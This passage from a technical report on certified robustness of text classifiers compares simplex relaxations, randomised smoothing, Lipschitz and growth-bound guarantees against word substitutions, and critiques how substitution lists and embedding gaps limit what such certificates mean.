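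The structure of the first layer helps explain the gain. In the Base network, each first-layer neuron takes input from a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, which is at most 48 of the image's 3,072 values. At most 96 of the 6,144 vertices that change the image can therefore affect the neuron's input. At the others, its input is the same as for the original image. If the neuron can switch on or off within the ball, the triangle relaxation overestimates its output at all these other vertices, whereas the simplex relaxation is exact there. Thousands of such neurons share one small budget, and the triangle relaxation mostly fails to account for this.

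Better optimization of the same relaxed problem would add very little. With the simplex relaxation, the fast method certified at most 1.3 points fewer images than Gurobi, and on most networks the difference was 0.6 or less. On MNIST, Gurobi's result is still 53 points below accuracy under attack. A second attack on that network, EAD, did no better than SLIDE, so loose bounds probably cause much of this gap. There is no corresponding Gurobi result for the dish classifier.

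(The paper gives 16.5 points as the largest gain from the simplex relaxation with Gurobi, but the largest difference in its own table is 14.5.)

Gurobi needed between 23 and 115 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 seconds for the fast method. It did not solve the problems for the Medium and Big networks within five minutes. Gurobi ran on four processor threads and the fast method on a graphics card, but the gap of roughly a thousandfold is large enough to allow for the difference in hardware. The extra inequalities did not slow Gurobi down much. On the Wide network, it was faster with the simplex relaxation, taking 72 seconds instead of 115.

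### Depth and the choice of baseline

The gain was between 8.9 and 14.4 points on networks with three hidden layers, 6.4 on the Big network, which has four, and only 2.6 on the Deep network, which has five. This is weak evidence that the gain shrinks with depth, because there is only one network at each of the two greater depths, and the Big network also had a smaller budget. But it fits the way the method works, since the simplex around the inputs is exact, while the simplices around later layers contain corners that no input can reach.

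Singh and colleagues also ran Active Set, a solver by De Palma and colleagues that uses the exact hull of a neuron over a box. In the first layer, it had to derive its upper bounds from the unit cube around the simplex.

| Network | Active Set, certified | Simplex, certified | Active Set, seconds | Simplex, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide | 43.0 | 44.6 | 4.45 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 45.5 | 48.0 | 4.63 | 0.04 |
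| CIFAR-10 Wide | 26.8 | 28.8 | 4.60 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide, normal training | 20.9 | 22.4 | 4.63 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 10.9 | 13.4 | 7.00 | 0.05 |

The simplex method is only 1.5 to 2.5 points more accurate than Active Set, which might have narrowed the gap with more than 100 iterations. The difference in speed is much more impressive. The two methods relax the neurons differently, so their upper bounds could complement each other, and Singh and colleagues suggest combining them.

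Every method in these comparisons started from the same limits on the hidden neurons, computed with 20 iterations of the triangle-only method. This makes the comparison of the final step fair, but the reported times seem to cover only that step. The triangle baseline also kept these limits fixed while optimizing the final bound. A verifier that optimizes the limits and the final bound together might certify more images with the triangle relaxation alone.

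### Experiments that are missing

Singh and colleagues did not test limited word substitutions, although the dilated simplex would fit their algorithm. Huang and colleagues' film-review sentences would be a good test, because exhaustive checking has established exactly how many are robust. Interval bounds failed to certify some of the robust sentences, and we don't know how many of those the simplex relaxation would certify.

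There is no text-only experiment either. One would be meaningful if it limited the number of words that could be added or substituted, since only a constant classifier is robust to arbitrary text.

The vocabulary of 1,000 words is also small compared with the 50,000 in the film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues. For a fixed network, each extra word the adversary may use adds a vertex, so true robust accuracy cannot rise. Rare words might be particularly harmful, since a word that occurs almost only in recipes for one dish is strong evidence for that dish. A larger vocabulary would increase computation mainly in the first layer, where the stored matrix has one column per word.

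Nobody seems to have trained a text classifier against the simplex bound. This could be done by differentiating the bound with respect to the network's weights, as Jia and colleagues did with interval bounds. Their results suggest that it would bring certified accuracy much closer to accuracy under attack. With arbitrary recipes, though, a network may be able to lower the training loss most easily by ignoring the text. A limited budget would make this less likely.

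Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only one class of architectures and did not let the adversary also change the photograph. They propose verifying classifiers that label advertisements and social media posts as illegal or hateful. Their specification would suit this task poorly, because the text is often what makes a post hateful. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study pictures and captions that are each harmless alone but harmful together. A classifier that kept its label for every caption would get such cases wrong.

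### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments or rerun them with a current verifier such as α,β-CROWN, so the figures from 2021 are still the only ones. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen discuss the method as related work but do not test it, and Chiu and colleagues do not compare their verifier with it. A modern verifier with case splitting might settle many of the 920 open pairs for network A.

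Later certificates for combined inputs limit the adversary more tightly. *MMCert* (2024) allows a bounded number of changes to the basic elements of each input, such as the pixels of an image. Delattre and colleagues allow a bounded number of changed tokens (words or pieces of words) together with a small Euclidean change to the image. Both certificates cover attacks that alter all the inputs at once, which Singh and colleagues' certificate does not, but neither covers a recipe rewritten from beginning to end.

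## Guarantees from random sampling and from bounded sensitivity

Interval bounds and the simplex relaxation work through a network neuron by neuron, so they need its weights and lose precision along the way. Two other approaches avoid this. One replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on many random variants of the text, where a few edits can change only a limited share of the votes. The other bounds how steeply the network's output can change, then compares this bound with how far an edit moves the input.

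### Voting over masked copies

The voting method is called randomised smoothing. It makes copies of a text of L words, each keeping the words at k randomly chosen positions and masking the rest. Let p_c be the probability that the base classifier assigns such a copy to class c. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest p_c.

Suppose that an adversary replaces r words. To compare the two texts, we mask the same positions in both. If none of the k visible positions is among the r changed ones, the two copies are identical and get the same class. There are C(L, k) ways to choose the visible positions, and C(L − r, k) of them avoid every change, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The two copies can therefore differ with probability at most

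Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k)/C(L, k),

and no p_c can move by more than Δ.

For L = 100, k = 10 and r = 3, the ratio is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.7265, so Δ is at most 0.274. If the correct class has a true probability above 0.774, it keeps more than half of the votes after any three replacements. With several classes, a lead of more than 2Δ over every other class also guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

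The guarantee holds for any replacement words, because the proof doesn't depend on which words are chosen. But the proof requires the original and altered texts to have the same length, so the guarantee doesn't cover added or deleted words.

Showing fewer words makes the vote more stable but gives the classifier less to work with. For a 100-word text and two classes, the trade-off looks like this:

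| Visible words | Largest shift after 3 changes | Most changes a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 3 |

### A guarantee with a stated confidence

The certificate applies only to the vote, so deploying the original network on unmasked text carries no guarantee. Using the vote requires running the network many times for every prediction.

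We can't compute p_c exactly for a typical text, since there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 words from 100. Instead, we estimate it from a random sample and allow for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on that error, the share observed in 1,000 copies exceeds the true share by more than 0.039 with probability at most 5%. In the example, 813 votes out of 1,000 are therefore enough for a certificate with 95% confidence. An exact binomial interval would require somewhat fewer votes.

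The 5% applies to each text separately, so in a test on 2,000 texts, up to 100 could receive a certificate by chance, although a larger sample or a stricter threshold reduces this number. Interval and simplex bounds have no such error rate, but they require access to the weights. Smoothing requires only the predicted labels, so it also works with a model behind a commercial interface.

### Masking an average

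If an averaged-embedding classifier drops the masked words, it averages the embeddings of the k visible ones. This is a much harsher version of the word dropout used by Iyyer and colleagues.

The copies' word-count vectors are centred on the original x, so their mean embeddings are centred on z = Ex. Their expected squared distance from z is

(σ²/k) × (L − k)/(L − 1),

where σ² is the average squared distance of the text's word vectors from z. For 10 visible words out of 100, this is σ²/11, so a copy's mean is typically about 0.3σ away from z. A network trained on full texts may handle such scattered inputs badly, and it usually helps to train it on masked ones.

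The program can also keep masked words in the average and represent each with the same mask vector. With 90 of 100 words masked, every mean is one tenth of the visible words' mean plus nine tenths of the mask vector. This shrinks and shifts all inputs in the same way, which the first layer can learn to undo.

When only one word is visible, smoothing turns any averaged-embedding network into a linear classifier. The probability p_c is the total share of the words that the network assigns to class c when given each one alone, so every word has a weight of 0 or 1.

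The vote can differ from the original prediction. In the four-word example, the network labels "a great film" positive, but only "great" is positive alone, so the vote is negative when each copy shows one word. With two words visible, "a great" and "great film" are positive and "a film" is negative, so the vote gives the right label. But one replacement can then change two of the three copies, which rules out a certificate and makes masking a poor fit for texts this short.

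### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (2020) was the first method of this kind for word substitutions. It replaces words with random related words instead of masking them. To make a copy, it draws a replacement for each word x independently and uniformly from a set P_x. If the adversary swaps x for a synonym x′, the replacement comes from P_x′ instead. The two sets are the same size, so we can pair the draws so that they agree with probability equal to the fraction of words the sets share. For several swaps, we multiply these fractions, and Δ is 1 minus the product.

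A certificate needs a lead of more than 2Δ, so the product of the overlaps must exceed one half. With 90% overlap per swap, the product is 0.53 after six swaps but 0.48 after seven. This does not yet explain how the method can certify a long review in which every word may change.

The method builds each word's set by linking words through chains of synonyms. If a linked group has at most 100 words, the whole group becomes the set for each of its members, so swapping words within the group doesn't affect the vote. In larger groups, each word's set contains the 100 linked words nearest to it. This approach is a softer version of giving all linked words the same vector.

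The maximum set size strongly affects both accuracy and certified accuracy. For a convolutional network on IMDB, a limit of 20 gave 88.47% accuracy on unaltered reviews but only 65.58% certified accuracy. A limit of 100 gave 88.09% and 81.16%, and a limit of 1,000 gave 67.54% and 65.13%. At 1,000 the vote is very stable, but much of the information needed to classify the review is lost.

In the same test, with every word open to substitution, the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74%. Smoothing has a clearer advantage with BERT, where it certified 87.35% and interval methods could not be used. On Amazon reviews, smoothing raised certified accuracy from 14.00% to 24.92%, which is still low.

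### From masking to CluCERT

In RanMASK (2021), Zeng and colleagues adapted to text a masking method that Levine and Feizi had used to hide pixels in images. Masked sentences are hard to read, so in SelfDenoise (2024), Ji and colleagues had a language model fill in the masked words. This requires many extra calls to a large model, and nothing checks whether the words it adds fit the sentence.

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, tries to fix both problems. A language model first ranks the input words by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them. It masks some of these at random and fills the gaps with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and from nearby word vectors. It then groups the resulting sentences by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes the vote within it.

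The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, with 2,000 inputs per dataset, 1,000 copies per input and 95% confidence. The table gives the average reported radius, which is the number of replaced words the vote should withstand. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
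| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping, the method's main new idea, adds only 0.07 to 0.13 words, but the method prepares copies about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise.

These radii are not strict certificates, however. The method multiplies Δ by a factor γ, meant to measure how often the class changes when a changed word is visible. A proof needs the worst-case value of γ over all edits, but the program sets γ to roughly p_c, which assumes that the network's vote is independent of whether a changed word is visible. In the 100-word example, this choice of γ lowers the required probability from 0.774 to about 0.69.

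The assumption fails when one word is decisive. Suppose each copy shows 30% of the words, and the network labels a copy positive whenever "great" is visible and in 45 of every 70 copies where it is hidden. The positive class then gets 75% of the votes. With γ = 0.75, the method calculates that this class keeps at least 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 52.5% of the votes after one replacement. But if the adversary replaces "great" with a word that turns every copy showing it negative, only 45% remain and the prediction flips.

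Another gap is that the proof treats two copies as identical if all changed words are masked. This fails if the program looks up synonyms of the masked word, as its description suggests, because a masked "great" and a masked "awful" would get different replacements. The bound on the shift also applies to votes among all copies, not to a recount within the largest group, and the copies of an edited text may group differently. Finally, the radius refers to the shortened input, and an edit to the full text might change which words the language model keeps.

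### How far an edit can move the mean

Sensitivity bounds keep the original network and need no sampling. They are especially simple for averaged embeddings. If a word with vector e is replaced by one with vector e′, the mean moves by exactly

‖e′ − e‖/L,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Now suppose that the margin m(z) has Lipschitz constant G, which means that it never changes by more than G times the distance between two inputs. Let dᵢ be the distance from the word at position i to its furthest permitted substitute. With a budget of δ swaps, the prediction is safe if

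m(z) > G × (sum of the δ largest dᵢ)/L.

The effect of one swap shrinks as the text gets longer. If every word may change, the right-hand side is G times the average dᵢ, and a longer text no longer makes it smaller.

We can get a valid G by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. In the four-word classifier, the hidden layer stretches vectors by at most 2.62 and the margin's weights multiply the length by at most √2, so G = 3.70 is valid. The steepest actual slope is √13, or about 3.61. In deeper networks the product is often far too large, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer does.

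Suppose the vocabulary has a fifth word, "superb", with the vector (2.6, 0). Substituting it for "great", which has the vector (3, 0), moves the mean vector of "a great film" by 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133. With G = 3.61, the margin can fall by at most 0.48. It started at 0.6, so the prediction cannot change. The true margin after the swap is 0.2. For "decent", the same calculation allows a drop of 1.8, which is more than 0.6, so it gives no certificate, and that swap does flip the prediction.

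### Growth bound matrices and tensors

A single constant treats all directions alike. The growth bound matrix, which *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduced in July 2025, has a separate entry M_ij for each output i and input coordinate j. The entry is an upper limit on the absolute slope of that output in that coordinate, for all inputs in the domain. If coordinate j changes by δ_j, the mean value theorem gives

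|change in output i| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

For the margin of the four-word classifier, the matrix entries are 3 and 2. The swap to "superb" changes only the first coordinate, so the bound is 3 × 0.133 = 0.4, which equals the true drop. But if both coordinates rise by the same amount t, the bound is 5t, although the margin changes by at most 2t. The bound is too large because the matrix, like interval bounds, doesn't account for changes that cancel.

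(The paper also claims that the matrix's largest entry is a Lipschitz constant. This holds if we measure input changes by the sum of their absolute values, but not for Euclidean distance. For the function x₁ + x₂, both entries are 1, yet moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the output by 2 over a distance of 1.41.)

The inequality is a sound basis for a certificate, but the paper uses it only as a training penalty. It adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss for convolutional networks, for LSTMs (recurrent networks with a memory) and for S4, a newer kind of sequence model. For the LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, the penalty covers only the last step in each direction, so it does not bound the effect of a word earlier in the sequence. No experiment compares the bound with a margin.

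The paper nevertheless reports "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this is the LSTM's accuracy under one attack, on a sample of 1,000 reviews. Another attack, which used synonyms from WordNet, lowered the same LSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the synonyms that attack could use, and the certified accuracy is unknown. The penalty still looks useful as a defence. A normally trained LSTM had at most 0.3% accuracy under these two attacks, and an epoch with the penalty took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

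*S-GBT*, the successor from June 2026, also penalizes curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. A tensor T bounds the second derivatives, and the paper proves, for LSTMs and convolutional networks, that output i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

This bound cannot be tighter than the older one, because the first sum is already a valid bound on its own and the second is never negative. Curvature would help if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text instead of their worst case over all inputs. Even then, the approach would not work for the ReLU classifiers in this report's main examples. A ReLU has zero curvature everywhere except at its kink, so a formula based on the slope and curvature at t = −1 would give no change up to t = 1, where the output has risen to 1.

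Again the paper computes no certified accuracies. Its headline figure of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, is accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts that the network already classified correctly. The network's accuracy on unaltered texts is 63.3%, so it classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The older matrix method's figure is 67.3%, apparently measured on texts that include initial errors. If so, correcting the tensor method's figures in the same way makes them lower than the matrix method's for all twelve combinations of network, dataset and attack.

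### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it certifies | Edits | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | The network | Listed substitutes | About two runs | Proof |
| Simplex relaxation | The network, if it averages embeddings | Any text, added words or a dilated simplex | Several backward passes | Proof |
| Masking | The vote | Any r replacements | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Proof up to a chosen error rate |
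| Random synonyms | The vote | Listed synonyms | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Proof up to a chosen error rate |
| Lipschitz constant | The network | Any edit with a bounded effect on the mean | One run, once G is known | Proof |
| Growth bound penalties, as tested | Nothing | Synonyms chosen by attacks | Extra training | Attack results only |

The certified accuracies of a network and a vote are not directly comparable because they describe different classifiers. For a small averaged-embedding classifier whose weights are available, smoothing's main advantage is that extra layers don't loosen its bound. The Lipschitz test is the easiest to run but probably certifies the least, so it is most useful as a quick first check.

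Sampling can also support a much weaker statement. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* samples random edits from the permitted set to estimate the share of permitted edits that leave the prediction correct. About 18,500 samples are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but they cannot rule out a single harmful edit among 10³¹. On IMDB, attacks fooled BERT more than 89.7% of the time by changing 4.5 words on average, even though random edits were harmless with probability above 0.9 in over 90% of the regions tested.

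The same paper points out that for a fixed budget, the time to check every permitted edit grows only polynomially with the length of the text. A 200-word review with eight substitutes per word has about 1.3 million variants with up to two swaps, and 674 million with up to three. An averaged-embedding classifier can evaluate each one by adding stored differences to the inputs of its first hidden layer. Checking every variant is therefore practical for one or two swaps, and it gives an exact answer without any of these bounds.

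## What a certificate does not say about meaning

A certificate proves that the classifier assigns the same class to every text in the perturbation set. To call the classifier robust, we also have to assume that this class is correct for every text in the set, and no verifier checks this. Huang and colleagues build the assumption into their specification, which requires the original text's true class to keep the highest score after every permitted edit. If one of those edits changes the correct class, a certificate proves that the classifier gets the edited text wrong.

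### How the substitution lists are made

Jia and colleagues take a word's substitutes from its neighbours within a set distance in the counter-fitted vector space. They then use a language model to score each substitute together with the six words on either side. They allow a substitute if it lowers the log-probability of this passage by no more than 5, so an allowed substitute can make the passage up to about 150 times less probable.

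The language model tests each swap alone, with the rest of the text unchanged. The adversary may then make all the swaps together, and nothing checks the combined result. In one positive review, the attack replaced "incredible" with "unthinkable", and "till" with "unless" where the writer couldn't wait till the DVD came out. Jia and colleagues limit this drift by computing the lists from the original text and letting each word change only once. The earlier attack that they adapted could replace the same word repeatedly.

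Huang and colleagues filter their paraphrase pairs by part of speech. This removes swaps between a noun and a verb, for example, but it can't separate two senses of an adverb. Their exhaustive check found a review of a film that "fails loudly in execution", which the network labelled negative until "aloud" replaced "loudly". The swap damages the sentence, since "loudly" here means conspicuously and "aloud" means audibly. Still, nobody would read "fails aloud" as praise, so the network's new label was wrong. For certification, a swap only has to preserve the correct label, not the meaning or grammar.

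Whether a swap preserves the label depends on the task. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing "good" with "best". This is harmless in most film reviews, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another, because a film can be good without being the best.

### Similarity does not chain

Two words can both be close to a third without being close to each other. This is why merging all linked neighbours puts "good" and "bad" in the same class.

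The same chains can make the specification contradict itself. Suppose that replacing "good" with one neighbour after another turns "a good film" into "a bad film". If every text on the way has a clear label, the correct label must change at some step. The specification for the text before that swap requires the text after it to have the wrong label, while the second text's own specification requires the right one, so no classifier can satisfy both. The language model may happen to exclude that swap, and some texts in between may have no clear label, but the neighbour lists do not prevent the conflict.

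The lists are also too short in places. Of the 50,000 vocabulary words, 24,389 have no neighbours, so a certificate doesn't cover any paraphrase that replaces one of them. A classifier can also gain certificates by relying on these words, as it could have by relying on unknown words if Jia and colleagues had not deleted them. They do not report how heavily the certified classifiers rely on words without neighbours.

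### What readers make of the substitutions

Jia and colleagues cite human ratings suggesting that the earlier attack's edits preserved the label, but they report no ratings for their modified lists. Ratings of other substitution attacks are mixed.

Some of the most favourable human ratings come from *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), in which three people judged each edited text. The substitute words came from WordNet.

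| Judgement | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classification result | 94% | 91% |
| Grammar, from 1 to 5 | 4.32 | 4.12 |
| Meaning kept, from 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a less favourable result for substitutes from the same source. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 word pairs alone and another 100 within an eleven-word passage. The WordNet substitutes scored worse in context, often because they matched a different sense of the original word. The two results are compatible, since a long review can keep its overall meaning even if several substitutions are bad. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that people may call two texts "similar" because they share most of their words, and recommends asking instead whether the edit preserves the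 meaning.

Word substitutions seem to preserve a text's label better than its meaning. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) lists errors such as "shooting" becoming "filming" and "claim responsibility" becoming "petition responsibility", yet its human judges classified the edited texts about as well as the originals.

Automatic filters don't reliably catch such errors. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that four widely used methods produce a large fraction of ungrammatical or meaning-changing substitutes, and that filtering by the similarity of word or sentence vectors does not necessarily exclude them. The lists of Jia and colleagues also rely on vector distances, so they may contain the same errors, although counter-fitting should at least remove many antonyms.

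People also find the task hard. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), an automatic checker found more grammatical errors in 34.7% of the tested texts after people substituted words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that human substitutes were closer to the original words than the substitutes chosen by every automated attack except a genetic one. But it measured closeness by the distance between word vectors, which may favour attacks that choose words in a similar way.

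Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators about 290 pairs of original and edited sentences. The edits were either rule-based (typos and simple word changes) or rephrasings by a language model, and did not include synonym swaps. Depending on the dataset and annotator, the label was judged still correct for 85% to 98% of the rule-based edits and 70% to 88% of the rephrasings. The annotators often disagreed about whether a label was still correct, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

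One of the datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Both annotators found that one rephrasing was close in meaning to the original but no longer fit its label. The original asked whether a computer having feelings would make "you" a computer or a human. The rephrasing changed "you" to "it", which turned a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general.

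The specification requires every edited text to keep the original text's label. Even excellent human ratings would not establish this, because they only estimate the share of edited texts that do. A review with 10³¹ variants probably has some whose label changes.

### Points that match no sentence

An embedding maps each sentence to a vector, but the set that a verifier examines also contains vectors that no sentence maps to. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term more broadly, for instance when an embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

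Casadio and colleagues measured the gap for networks that classify Sentence-BERT vectors, which come from a transformer rather than from averaging fixed word vectors. They used the verifier ERAN to try to prove, for each box around one or more sentence vectors, that the network assigns a single class to the whole box. They then generated new variants of the original sentences and measured the share that fell inside the boxes, which they call generalisability. The table gives both results, in per cent, for a network without robust training.

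| Boxes | Robot questions, verified | Robot questions, new sentences inside | Medical questions, verified | Medical questions, new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (±0.005) | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Larger cubes (±0.05) | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Boxes around edited sentences | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |

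Almost all of the small medical cubes were verified, but they contain only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Boxes around edited sentences are verified more often than cubes of ±0.05 and contain more of the new sentences. Robust training helps further, and after it α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of these boxes for the medical questions.

The generalisability figures are easy to misread because they include sentences in boxes that the verifier could not certify. The single box for the robot questions contains 50.91% of the new sentences, but none of them has a guarantee. The share of new sentences inside verified boxes would be a more useful number.

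A third measure, the embedding error, is the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of another class. For example, a language model rephrased a question about whether the user was chatting to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If this sentence falls inside a verified box, the network will provably classify it as a question about the chatbot's identity, even though it isn't one. How much this matters depends on the class. A filter that provably accepts a dangerous request as safe is much worse than one that blocks some harmless questions.

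### The gap for averaged embeddings

For averaged embeddings, we can calculate much of the gap, because the map from word shares to means is linear. Given a point z, we can use a linear program to look for non-negative word shares x that sum to 1 and satisfy Ex = z. If there are none, z lies outside the convex hull of the word vectors, and no text comes arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise, for 300-dimensional vectors, there is a solution that uses at most 301 different words, and we can read off their shares. A long enough text with approximately these shares comes as close to z as we like.

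For a text of fixed length with a list for every word, the earlier random-sampling argument also bounds the distance to the nearest permitted text. A point in the hull gives each position a mixture of its listed words, and we draw one word from each mixture. If D is the largest distance between the vectors of two words on the same list, some permitted text has a mean within

D/√(2L)

of the point. For a 200-word review, this is D/20. If the margin has Lipschitz constant G and is below −G·D/√(2L) anywhere in the hull, some permitted text therefore has a negative margin. A verifier that finds such a point has found a real failure, at least under the rules for substitution.

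Because the embedding is linear, it maps two texts to the same mean exactly when E(x − x′) = 0. With 50,000 words and 300 dimensions, the word shares can change in at least 49,699 independent directions without changing the mean.

The simplex constraint ensures that the linear program considers only valid word shares, but not that a text with those shares makes sense. The program might return 40% "unless", 35% "period" and 25% "wicked", which add up to 100% but don't form a sentence.

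### What averaging hides

One of Casadio and colleagues' edits changes the order of words, as in "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?" An averaged-embedding classifier is automatically robust to this edit because averaging ignores word order.

Some reorderings change the correct label. Jia and colleagues reproduce a review that praises an original film and criticizes its sequel. Suppose a shorter review of the sequel reads "the original sparkles, the sequel drags". Swapping "original" and "sequel" turns it into a recommendation but leaves the word-count vector unchanged. Word order also matters for entailment, since "a man chases a dog" does not follow from "a dog chases a man". A classifier that averages the word vectors in each sentence separately must nevertheless give this pair the same output as a pair of identical sentences.

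Two texts can contain the same words equally often, in a different order, and have opposite labels. A bag-of-words classifier that labels one of them correctly must get the other wrong. On a test set of such pairs, its accuracy is exactly 50% if it always chooses one of the two labels, and its certified accuracy can't be higher. Tighter bounds and certified training can't raise this limit, because the input to the first hidden layer doesn't include word order.

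Insensitivity can make certificates look better than they are. A classifier that labels every review positive keeps its prediction under any edit, and its certified accuracy is limited only because the metric counts just the reviews it classifies correctly. But correctness is checked only on the original text, so certified accuracy doesn't account for edits that should have changed the label.

A different specification can test for some kinds of insensitivity. Casadio and colleagues describe 2020 work by Welbl and colleagues that used interval bounds to verify that a model does not become more confident when words are deleted. A classifier that ignores its input would also pass, so this test still needs to be combined with an accuracy requirement.

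### A necessary condition

Jia and colleagues describe robustness to substitutions as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language. If every listed swap preserves the label, a classifier that changes its answer after a swap has made a mistake, whatever its architecture. A stated list of swaps also lets researchers compare classifiers on the same edits, which is difficult when each paper tests against its own attack.

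An explicit list is also easy to correct. Deleting a bad substitute makes the perturbation set smaller, so every existing certificate remains valid. If people reviewing the list only remove entries, a network's certified accuracy can rise but never fall. Adding missing synonyms requires new proofs, but these take seconds with interval bounds.

This is a good defence of publishing certificates with their lists, but it supports the current lists only as far as their swaps are valid. A classifier that correctly distinguishes "till" from "unless" may lose a certificate that a classifier treating them alike keeps. On 1,000 film reviews, the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues leads their averaged-embedding classifier by 5.3 percentage points in certified accuracy. Having people check the lists for those reviews, then recomputing both figures, would show whether the lead depends on bad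 substitutes.
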